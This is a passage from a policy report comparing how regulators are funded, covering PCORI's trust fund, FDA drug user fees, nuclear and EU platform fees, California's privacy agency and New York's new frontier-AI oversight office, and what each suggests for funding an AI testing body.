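PCORI gets 80% of the fund, and the rest goes to the health department to spread the findings and improve research data.

| Fiscal year | Paid out by the trust fund | PCORI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $150m | $120m |
| 2013 | $361m | $289m |
| 2014 | $470m | $376m |
| 2015 | $495m | $396m |
| 2016 | $586m | $469m |
| 2017 | $595m | $476m |
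| 2018 | $615m | $492m |
| 2019 (estimate) | $703m | $563m |
| 2024 | $763m | $607m |

In 2015 GAO expected the institute to receive $3.5 billion over its first ten years. It received about $3.2 billion, or 92% of the expected amount. In fiscal 2024 the trust fund took in $443 million from the charge, $320 million from the fixed appropriation and $6 million in interest, according to the Treasury's accounts for the fund (Bureau of the Fiscal Service, *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*, 2024).

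The charge differs from the fees that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration, because the institute mostly studies treatments that the payers did not make. Insurers have an interest in the results, since they save money when a cheap treatment works as well as an expensive one. But the Internal Revenue Service collects the charge from all of them, and an insurer that dislikes a study cannot withhold payment.

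Mandatory money can still depend on the White House budget office to release it. *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*, on OpenOMB, a site that publishes the office's funding decisions, shows the office releasing the fund's money for the year. It also lists about $38 million in automatic cuts, and $35 million withheld earlier that had become available again. For this fund, the automatic cuts seem mostly to delay the money.

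The head of GAO, who works for Congress, appoints most of the institute's board. The president nominates the head of GAO for a 15-year term but does not choose the people who run the institute. A private firm audits the institute's accounts every year, and GAO reviews that audit. For fiscal 2025 the auditors found the accounts sound and reported no serious weakness in financial controls. GAO also reviews the institute's work about every five years, even though its own head appoints most of the board.

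### When the first ten years ran out

The trust fund was due to close on September 30, 2019, and Congress did not pass a long-term renewal in time. Although the fund was meant to operate outside the appropriations process, two stopgap appropriations laws kept it open until December 20, when a year-end appropriations package renewed it through fiscal 2029.

The approaching deadline probably slowed the institute's work before any funding stopped. In fiscal 2019 it committed $209 million to new awards, well under half of its share of the fund that year. Its studies take five years on average, so managers who may lose next year's income have to reserve enough money to finish those already under way. After the renewal, new awards rose to $284 million in 2020, $494 million in 2021 and $675 million in 2024. The problem will return soon, because an average study that starts in 2027 will end about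 three years after the fund closes.

The renewal left the institute better off. Congress dropped the Medicare transfers but replaced the $150 million appropriation with a schedule in *26 U.S.C. § 9511* that rises from $275.5 million in 2020 to $399 million in 2029. A coalition, the Friends of PCORI Reauthorization, lobbied for the institute, and the Partnership to Improve Patient Care's *Friends of PCORI Reauthorization Coalition Commends Congress for Extending Funding* records its thanks to Congress.

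Mandatory funding can run for much less than ten years. The Affordable Care Act also created a fund for community health centers, with separate sums for each year starting at $1 billion in 2011 (*42 U.S.C. § 254b–2*). Congress has since had to extend it repeatedly, sometimes for only a few months. The Senate Finance Committee's *Bipartisan Health Care Act* (2025) groups it with diabetes programs under the heading "Public Health Extenders." Congress also has to pay for these renewals. In December 2017 it briefly extended funding for the health centers and children's health insurance, partly by taking $750 million from the prevention fund, which did not need renewal.

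The trust fund provides mandatory money to both PCORI, a nonprofit, and a government agency, but PCORI has avoided the kind of upheaval the agency has gone through. Most of the health department's fifth of the fund goes to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which is supposed to bring the findings to doctors. In March 2025 the department announced staff cuts and a plan to fold the agency into a new office. GAO could not tell whether a long-delayed evaluation of the agency's work would ever take place. *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026), from AABB, an association of blood banks, reports that the administration proposed ending most of the agency's operations in fiscal 2027. PCORI depends on the agency to help put its findings into medical practice, but between 2016 and March 2025 the agency did so for only one PCORI study.

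### What the institute may not study

The 2010 law reserved three of PCORI's 21 board seats for makers of drugs, medical devices and diagnostic tests, and three for private insurers and employers. Members must withdraw from a decision if they or their close relatives have a financial stake in it, and the institute must publish conflicts of interest. It also may not accept gifts, a stricter rule than Britain's AI Security Institute follows with its research partners. The industry seats carry less risk of capture than they might, because a study showing that a cheap drug works as well as an expensive one helps the insurers on the board and hurts the manufacturers. A board for an AI testing body with seats only for AI developers would lack these opposing interests.

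Companies with expensive products got more protection from the statute than from the board. The statute bars the institute from including recommendations on payment, coverage or treatment in its published findings (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The institute also has a policy, which it bases on the law, of not funding cost-effectiveness studies. Since the 2019 renewal, its studies have had to consider economic effects such as patients' out-of-pocket costs. So a PCORI study can report that one drug works no better than another and costs patients more, but not that the drug is poor value or that insurers should stop paying for it.

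Industry capture is too simple an explanation for the limits on the institute. Manufacturers wanted them, but in 2009 many politicians also feared that the government would use such research to ration care, and disability groups objected to putting a price on a year of life. Congress wrote the limits into law before the institute existed. The institute's opponents accepted its secure funding along with a narrow remit.

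Critics have also accused the institute of avoiding the comparisons that Congress created it to make. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that supported the health law, found in 2014 that only a third of the institute's funding went to comparing treatments, according to its *Re-Evaluating the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute*. A later count found 58%. The institute has also funded larger trials since 2014, including an $18 million comparison of high and low doses of aspirin and the $11 million comparison of aspirin with heparin. Stakeholders GAO interviewed for its 2025 review suggested that PCORI fund studies to fill gaps identified by medical guideline writers. The institute replied that it already talks to those writers and encourages applicants to look for such gaps.

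Those trials answered useful questions, but they are a weak test of the institute's willingness to challenge drug manufacturers, because aspirin and heparin are old drugs and no manufacturer had much to lose. A series of studies comparing expensive new drugs with cheap old ones would be a better test. People who deal with the institute view it favorably overall. In GAO's 2018 review, most of them said its work with patients had changed how researchers conduct studies, according to the AAMC, which represents medical schools and whose members receive some of the institute's funding.

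### Why one fund held and the other was drained

The most important difference is probably that an institution depends on the trust fund. Most of the fund's money can go only to PCORI, which would close without it, so the institute's board, employees and hundreds of research teams have a reason to defend it. The prevention fund has no staff of its own, and its money goes to agencies that have other budgets, so a cut means a slightly smaller grant somewhere in the CDC. Still, 111 health organizations wrote to the Senate in 2023 to oppose further cuts. By then they were arguing mainly that the fund supplied more than a tenth of the CDC's budget, which meant they were defending ordinary spending that the fund had replaced.

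The wording of the two laws widened the difference. Appropriators could direct the prevention fund because its founding law allowed them to, and the fund's purposes were broad enough to cover almost anything in public health, even insurance enrollment. The trust fund's money is available to PCORI "without further appropriation" for one kind of research.

Cutting the institute's fund would also have saved less money. The prevention fund was larger and permanent, so sponsors of other bills could take billions of dollars in future savings from it. The institute's fund was due to close in 2019 and offered no savings after that date, so its expiry date, normally a weakness, may have protected it between renewals. Much of its income also came from a charge. If Congress had ended the research, it would have been under pressure to end the charge too, which would have cost the Treasury revenue.

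The prevention fund's history is a reason to be wary of a general "AI safety fund" distributed by the commerce secretary. A law modeled on PCORI would instead name a single testing body as the recipient, impose a compulsory charge on the many businesses that buy AI services rather than the few that build the models, and have someone outside the executive branch choose the board. A private nonprofit would find it harder to work with classified information, which matters for tests of nuclear and biological risk. Developers would also have a strong reason to seek a clause like the one that benefits drug manufacturers, allowing the body to publish what a model did in testing but not to recommend against its release.

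## The Food and Drug Administration and fees paid by drug companies

Drug companies pay about three-quarters of what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on reviewing new drugs, and the FDA then decides whether the companies may sell those drugs. PCORI mostly avoids that conflict, but the FDA has faced it since 1992, so its record is a good test of the prediction that fees give companies influence mainly where the companies help negotiate the terms.

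### The bargain of 1992

In the decades before 1992, critics of the FDA complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. Reviews averaged more than 29 months in 1992, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which companies would pay fees and the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers and commit to deadlines.

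Officials call these deadlines performance goals. The FDA aims to decide nine out of ten standard applications within ten months, and "priority" applications, for drugs that promise a significant improvement, within six. It can meet a goal by rejecting a drug, and it pays no fine for missing one. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and a poor record would weaken the industry's support for the next renewal. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) describe the real penalty as the possible loss of tens of millions of dollars for staff.

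Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees*, a company pays a one-time fee when it applies to sell a drug and a yearly program fee for each approved product. In fiscal 2026 the full application fee was about $4.7 million and the program fee about $442,000. A formula determines each year's revenue target, and the FDA sets the fees to raise 20% of it from applications and 80% from program fees.

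These details remove most of the FDA's direct financial reward for approving a drug. A company pays the application fee whatever the FDA decides. An approved product owes yearly fees, but because the revenue target is set in advance, those fees mainly lower what other companies pay. One application brings in about 0.3% of a year's fee revenue, so the FDA could lose any single applicant without much trouble, unlike a laboratory that depended on fees from a few AI developers.

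### Company money that still needs a vote

Although drug companies pay the fees, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) classes them as discretionary appropriations. The FDA may collect and spend them only "to the extent and in the amount provided in advance in appropriations Acts." But appropriators have little reason to withhold the fees. The fees offset the spending in the bill's total, so withholding them would not free money for other programs.

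Congress also tried to stop the fees from replacing taxpayers' money, the way the prevention fund's money later replaced ordinary appropriations. The FDA must refund the fees if its ordinary appropriation for salaries and expenses falls below the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. It must also spend at least as much from ordinary appropriations on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation, though a small shortfall is allowed.

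Both floors are now low. In fiscal 2025 the ordinary appropriation was $3.52 billion against a floor of $1.59 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The agency spent $399 million of ordinary money on drug review, against a floor of $288 million. Congress could cut the agency's ordinary funding by more than half without going below the $1.59 billion floor.

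The floors never limited the share of costs that fees could cover. The Congressional Research Service reports that fees covered 7% of the drug review program's costs in fiscal 1993 and 75% in 2023. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* put the share at about half in 2008. In fiscal 2025 the FDA spent $1.36 billion in fees on the program alongside the $399 million in ordinary money, so fees covered about 77%.

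Unspent fees don't expire, and the fee formula is designed to keep 10 to 14 weeks' worth in reserve. The FDA carried $414 million into October 2025, when a 43-day government shutdown began, but it could not use about $78 million of that because no act of Congress had released it. The FDA spends about $160 million in fees over 43 days, so the rest of the reserve could have covered that spending twice.

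Reviewers therefore kept working on applications already filed. But the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee, because it had no authority to collect fees for fiscal 2026 until Congress passed an appropriation. An AI testing office under the same rules could have finished the tests it had started, but could not have begun testing a model submitted during the shutdown.

### What the fees bought

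The FDA's drug center had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. By fiscal 2025, fees and ordinary appropriations together supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff on drug review across the agency. In *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, Olson credits the program with a 50% increase in review speed. The Chamber puts the median approval time at 12 months for standard drugs and 8 months for priority ones. Those medians equal the review goals of ten and six months plus the two months the FDA normally takes to accept an application, so the typical approval now arrives at about the deadline.

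The Chamber represents the companies that pay the fees, and it attributes the whole improvement to them. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) offer firmer evidence from 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. They found that reviews took 3.3 months less for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than its source. If so, taxpayer funding could have produced most of the same improvement.

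Company fees gave the FDA a large budget but did not guarantee that it could hire. In fiscal 2025 it collected about $98 million more than it spent. A workload adjustment in the fee formula had paid for four new reviewer posts in the drug center, but the center filled only one. In March 2025 the health department, which still controlled the agency's staffing, announced that it was cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said it would spare drug reviewers.

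### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who had earlier studied budget signals and agency closures, suspected that reviewers were rushing to meet their deadlines. In March 2008 he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the first group, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or gained a "black-box" warning, the strongest that the FDA puts on a label, compared with 3% of the second.

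FDA staff checked the study against the agency's records and found mistakes. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections, but said the agency's own records had also missed warnings. His revised figures, which KFF Health News reported that July, cover approvals from 1993 to 2005. They show problems in 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and in 5% of the other 226. That is about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

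Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with more data. They first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. It then dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. Before Congress introduced the deadlines, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in either the fourth or the eighth.

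They then followed 337 drugs after approval. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The estimates adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. Data on advisory committees suggested that this happens because discussions of warning labels and risk management get cut short as the deadline approaches.

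Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, and that with clean data the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also written the agency's 2008 objection, so he was defending his employer. Carpenter also had a stake, since he had published the original claim.

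The most natural alternative explanation is that reviewers take longer over drugs that worry them, so these drugs tend to be approved closer to the deadline and would have more problems later even if nobody had hurried. To address this, the 2012 study compared late approvals with drugs approved at a similar point in their review before 1992, and it reports that the link held. The published evidence shows clearly that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. They plausibly also made approvals less safe, but the estimate of that effect rests on a small number of bad outcomes.

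### The deadline and the payer

Studies of review deadlines do not show the effect of industry funding. Companies paid into the same pool for drugs approved near the deadline and drugs approved months earlier, so the source of the money can't explain a difference between the two groups. Congress could impose the same deadlines on an agency that taxpayers fund entirely, and reviewers would presumably rush in the same way.

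Regulators rush even without formal deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. December accounts for 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, more than twice what an even spread over the year would give. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. A regulator's source of funding does not change between November and December, so it does not explain the December surge. A publicly funded AI testing office could make similar mistakes if it rushed to finish an evaluation before a company's launch.

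Comparisons of drugs approved before and after 1992 have produced conflicting results. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, found no statistically significant change in the rate of safety withdrawals. Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval*, reports a later study in which black-box warnings and withdrawals had become more common. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of fees, because deadlines and extra staff arrived at the same time.

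In a survey by the health department's inspector general, 18% of FDA reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations, although the survey could not show whether the pressure came from deadlines, managers or the companies. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested whether capture explained big companies' shorter waits, using 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000. They attributed the advantage mainly to reviewers' familiarity with companies that apply often and to a preference for early treatments for a disease. Even without capture, familiarity favors incumbents, and a body that tests AI models would see the same few developers repeatedly.

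The strongest sign of the drug companies' influence is the restriction on how the FDA could spend their fees. The 1992 act limited the fees to work between a company's application and the FDA's decision, the part companies wanted done faster. The FDA could not use them to monitor drugs already on sale until later renewals of the act. For years, the agency's growing source of money therefore could not pay for finding errors that a rushed review might cause. If AI developers paid only for tests before release, the testing body would have to rely on money from Congress to monitor released models.

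### Renewing the fees every five years

Companies have their best chance to shape the terms when the fees come up for renewal. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry, publishes them in a "commitment letter" for public comment and sends them to Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged.

The FDA's current authority to collect the fees expires on September 30, 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the agency could no longer collect more than three-quarters of the program's money, so lawmakers treat the renewal as a must-pass bill. According to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, managers in past cycles prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as the expiration date approached. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the reversion point is very bad for everyone, which strengthens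 whoever writes the proposal, in this case the FDA and the companies together.

Patient and consumer groups take part in separate consultations. The FDA (2026) held the seventh of these, a half-hour online meeting, on May 20, 2026, after its negotiations with industry had ended. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that those negotiations turned a planned $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug in people abroad into a $2 million fee cut for companies that do so in the United States. Both versions served the Trump administration's priorities.

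The FDA published the proposed letter for fiscal 2028 through 2032 on August 14 and took comments until October 16. Two of its terms relate to the deadline problem. The agency could extend a deadline once at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). It would also give companies its comments on a drug's label one to two months before the deadline, a stage at which discussion may have been cut short, according to the 2012 study. The letter is due in Congress by January 15, 2027, and Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) sets out the steps. A senior FDA official does not expect the midterm elections to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

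The prediction about fees is fairly accurate for the FDA. The law requires companies to pay and a formula sets the amount, so no company can threaten to withhold its money over an unwelcome decision. But companies bargain over the agency's deadlines and priorities, and they have used those negotiations to push for faster decisions.

### A fee per application or a levy on everyone

The FDA used to raise a third of its fee revenue from applications and now aims for a fifth. Application fees are less predictable than its other fees, and in fiscal 2024 they fell short of the target. A drug company can't avoid them by not applying, because it needs the FDA's approval to sell its drugs. Testing at the US center is voluntary, so charging AI developers a fee for each model would encourage them to submit fewer. A yearly levy on all large developers would cost a company the same whether or not it submitted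 a model.

| Charge | Who pays | Basis | Can the body spend it without a yearly vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug fees | Makers of prescription drugs | Each application, and yearly for each approved product | No |
| US nuclear fees | Reactor owners and other license holders and applicants | Hours of review, and a yearly fee | No |
| EU platform fee | Very large platforms and search engines | Yearly, by number of users | Yes, for supervision |

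A 2019 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, to recover nearly all its budget from the industry, apart from activities that Congress excludes. The Commission bills companies by the hour for work on their requests and spreads the remaining cost across license holders as annual fees, which exceed $5 million for each operating reactor. Owners owe the annual fee even in years when they make no requests. Congress still votes on the Commission's budget every year, and the fees repay the Treasury.

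Applicants billed by the hour have a reason to complain about every extra question. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to enforce the deadline by capping the hourly fees it could recover. If a review needs more time than the cap covers, the agency must find other money to pay for it. Industry supplies most of the agency's money, but this limit on its income came from the White House.

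Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, the European Commission charges the largest platforms an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The fee is based on each service's average monthly users, as SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) explains. The law caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income. A platform cannot avoid the fee by refusing to cooperate, because the duty to pay depends on its size.

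Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court. On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting those fees but kept them provisionally in force, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The judges held that the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that they found no error in the duty to pay and gave the Commission at most 12 months from the date the judgments became final to correct its procedure. Tar and Newman's *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (2025) notes that the court did not decide whether the Commission could rely on third-party data to count users.

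Meta expected to owe only about €11 million for 2024, so the amount alone hardly explains the lawsuit. It had complained that loss-making platforms pay nothing, leaving the others with a larger share. New York's charge on AI developers could face the same dispute, because several leading AI companies lose money. Those companies would avoid a levy based on profit, but not one based on revenue or the computing power used in training.

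## State bodies with AI duties in California and New York

The California Privacy Protection Agency writes and enforces rules for companies that use personal data, including companies that let software decide who gets a loan or a job. California's voters have guaranteed the agency a yearly sum since 2020. New York's new office will collect safety reports from the companies that build the most advanced models, and the state will soon bill large AI developers for the cost of overseeing them. Neither body tests models, but unlike the US center, both have duties and a source of money written into statute.

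### California's guaranteed $10 million

Californians created the agency in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24 with about 56% of the vote. The measure, *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), gave it $5 million for the first year and "ten million dollars ($10,000,000) adjusted for cost-of-living changes" for every year after that. The money comes from the General Fund, the state's main account. The legislature must add any more money the agency needs, but decides how much that is. The $10 million is mandatory funding, and anything above it is discretionary.

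California's legislature can't change a law that voters passed unless voters approve the change or the measure allows it. Proposition 24 allows amendments by a simple majority of each house with the governor's signature, but they must be "consistent with and further the purpose and intent of this act." A bill to raise the $10 million would pass that test easily. Defenders of a bill to cut it would have to show that giving the regulator less money is good for privacy, and a court could strike the bill down. Congress faced no such test when it cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding cap by a single vote.

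Legislators amended the funding section in 2024 but kept the guarantee of $10 million a year, according to the current text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.199.95*. They have loosened the rules for the fund that holds privacy penalties. The original measure required the state to invest 91% of what remained in the fund after court and Justice Department costs, according to the California Secretary of State's 2020 voter guide. A 2025 budget bill summarized by CalMatters made 45% of the leftover money available to the agency for one year and included a declaration that this furthered the voters' purposes. The agency now draws part of its budget from the fund, which gives it a small financial reason to seek penalties.

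One obvious weakness of the lock is that companies can also sponsor ballot measures. On the same 2020 ballot, Uber, Lyft and other gig companies spent more than $200 million to win a measure that exempted them from a state labor law.

### What the guarantee pays for

At first the agency couldn't spend all the money. The California State Controller's Office records that the agency used about $4.3 million of the $10.2 million in the 2022 Budget Act. It was building a staff from nothing and still had only 47 employees in March 2025, according to a briefing for its board, *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira, 2025).

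The cost-of-living increase was not automatic either. Slides from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2023) show that it had not requested the adjustment in earlier years. When the board told staff to ask for it, the agency received $1,215,000 for the accumulated increase and a one-time $602,000 for the years it had missed. In 2026, most of the adjustment took the form of a $178,000 request for one procurement employee, which legislative staff reviewed like any other budget request.

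| Fiscal year | General Fund | Data-broker fees | Privacy penalties | Total | General Fund share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 (spent) | $11.9m | $2.3m | None | $14.2m | 84% |
| 2025–26 (budget) | $12.4m | $3.8m | $0.4m | $16.6m | 75% |
| 2026–27 (budget) | $12.6m | $5.7m | $1.3m | $19.7m | 64% |

The first row comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Administrative & Budget Update* (2025), and the others come from Chitambira's update of the same title (2026). The General Fund amount is 26% above the original $10 million. Prices have risen by about that much since 2020, so the whole amount is probably guaranteed money.

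The agency's budget rose by $3.1 million in 2026–27, and only $204,000 of that came from the General Fund. The rest came mainly from fees on data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.99.81* shows that the agency can spend those fees only "upon appropriation by the Legislature." The small General Fund increase fits the prediction that a standing budget stays near its original figure. But the guarantee has not stopped the agency from growing, because legislators could add fee money each year without reopening the guaranteed sum. The governor's January 2026 budget proposed $3.5 million from broker fees, according to Chitambira's February 2026 update, and the final budget had $5.7 million.

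The agency says its funding has not kept up with its work, according to a March 2026 agenda of the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). It had received more than 10,000 consumer complaints since 2023, over 6,000 of them in 2025. Each enforcement attorney had about 58 cases and spent a quarter of their time sorting complaints. For more than a year, the agency had also moved staff from general privacy investigations to a new law on data brokers. Agencies have an incentive to emphasize their workload when they ask for money, but the committee's staff recommended approving all six enforcement posts, with funding for two years.

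Even a fully staffed agency would be small compared with the companies it regulates. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $13 million on lobbying in Washington in a single year, according to AdExchanger's *Does the California Privacy Protection Agency Have Enough Resources to Fight Big Tech?*

### How the automated decision rules shrank

Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules letting people learn about automated decisions and opt out of them. The first public draft, in November 2023, covered any technology that used computation, even in part, to make a decision or help a person make one. Critics said this definition could include a spreadsheet.

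In November 2024 the board voted 4 to 1 to start formal rulemaking on a revised draft. The dissenter, Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had sponsored Proposition 24, thought the draft went well beyond privacy. The final version was much narrower.

| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Tools that replace human decisions or are a key factor in them | Tools that replace or "substantially replace" human decisions |
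| Decisions covered | Lending, housing, education, jobs, health care, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods | Lending, housing, education, jobs, health care |
| Advertising based on a company's own data about its customers | Covered | Dropped |
| Profiling of workers, students and people in public places | Covered | No opt-out; some uses still require a risk assessment |
| Training AI on personal data | Covered | No opt-out; some uses still require a risk assessment |

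The first row matters most. The 2024 draft would have covered an employer that uses software to score job applicants if a manager relied heavily on the scores. The final rules don't cover that employer if the manager understands the scores, reviews them along with other information and has the authority to decide differently.

Business groups led the opposition. *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, from the state's chamber of commerce (CalChamber), warned of $14 billion in business costs and more than 100,000 lost jobs over ten years, and attributed both figures to the agency. Those estimates covered a whole package that included cybersecurity audits, and the cost figure did not subtract the savings the agency expected from fewer cyberattacks. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency Seeks to Advance Proposed Regulations* made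 the legal argument that voters had created a right to refuse some targeted advertising but not all of it.

In February 2025 a group of state legislators told the agency that AI policy belonged to the legislature. In late April Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to warn of unintended consequences and high costs for the state's technology industry. Privacy groups and unions urged the board not to weaken the rules. The governor's letter can't fully explain the cuts that followed, because the board had already asked its staff for narrower options on April 4. The board accepted major cuts on May 1 and sent the final text for state legal approval on July 24, as the National Law Review reports. The approval came in September, and companies must comply with the automated decision rules by January 1, 2027.

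Agency staff estimated that the changes would lower the first-year cost of the automated decision rules from $834 million to $143 million. They also expected about 90% of the businesses covered by the earlier draft to fall outside the new one.

The guarantee protected the agency's funding during this fight but did little to protect its rules. The General Fund appropriation rose in the same summer that the board finished the text of the rules, and there is no public sign that anyone threatened to cut it. Politicians could influence the board more directly through its membership. The governor appoints two of the five members, including the chair, and the attorney general, the Senate and the Assembly speaker appoint one each. Members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them.

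The companies got most of what they asked for from a regulator whose basic budget they could not change, but it would be too simple to call this capture. Proposition 24 itself orders the agency to strengthen privacy "while giving attention to the impact on businesses." The agency said the cuts would make the rules simpler for businesses to implement, and did not mention its own funding in that explanation. A narrow rule is also easier to defend in court. An agency that depended on a yearly vote might have conceded sooner or conceded more, but nothing in this episode shows that it would have.

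### New York's oversight office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memo, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity." She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, which take effect on January 1, 2027.

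The bill legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act drops the ban and caps fines at $1 million and $3 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final deal also sent developers' safety reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, instead of to the attorney general.

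The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours, while California's similar law allows 15 days. Large developers must also send the office a summary every three months of any risks from using their models internally, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. From 2028 the office will report each year to the governor and legislative leaders and recommend any changes to the law. It can write rules and require further disclosures. It has no power to test a model or block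 its release, and the incident reports it receives are exempt from the state's public records law.

The office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), was slow to start. Hochul announced its first full-time employee on September 21, 2026, nine months after she signed the act. Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by January 1.

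The attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own AI enforcement unit a week later and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Her unit will bring the cases that carry the larger fines. Keshav Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that states share the confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use. That would let other states benefit from New York's office without building their own.

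### How the department charges the industry

Large developers pay for the office. The act requires the department to charge them "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. The penalties are light, at $1,000 a day for failing to file plus any unpaid charges.

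The department already recovers its costs from the firms it supervises, but with different degrees of freedom.

| Who pays | How the department divides the cost |
|---|---|
| Insurers | By the premiums each one collects in New York, a formula in the statute |
| Banks and similar firms | In proportions the superintendent considers "just and reasonable" |
| Large AI developers | "Pro rata," with no stated basis |

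The lack of a set basis for dividing the cost could matter a great deal with so few companies paying. If the office costs $5 million and five companies register, equal shares would be $1 million each. If the department divides the cost in proportion to total revenue, Google's parent company would pay many times as much as Anthropic, though both build models that need close attention. The choice could lead to a lawsuit like those Meta and TikTok filed over their European fees.

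The act sets no expiry date for the charge, so developers will have fewer chances to bargain than drug companies have with the FDA. They can still lobby over the department's rules.

Even with the charge, legislators will still decide each year how much the office may spend, because New York's constitution forbids spending state money without an appropriation, including money that an agency collects from industry. But they can let the office grow without using tax revenue, and the act doesn't cap its costs, so expansion is easier than it would be under a fixed sum if legislators want it. The charges can't begin before the act takes effect, so the department presumably paid for the office's first months from other funds.

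### The federal threat to both

President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has since asked Congress to override state laws on AI development. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could. DWT names the California and New York laws on frontier models as likely targets. Federal privacy bills are a separate threat to California's privacy agency, and Alston & Bird's *May Flowers Bring Fresh Insight from CalPrivacy* describes the agency board's opposition to them in May 2026. By its own terms, Proposition 24 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode both states' laws, California's agency could keep its guaranteed $12.6 million with less to enforce, while New York's office would lose both its duties and its income, because developers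 pay only for the cost of administering the RAISE Act.
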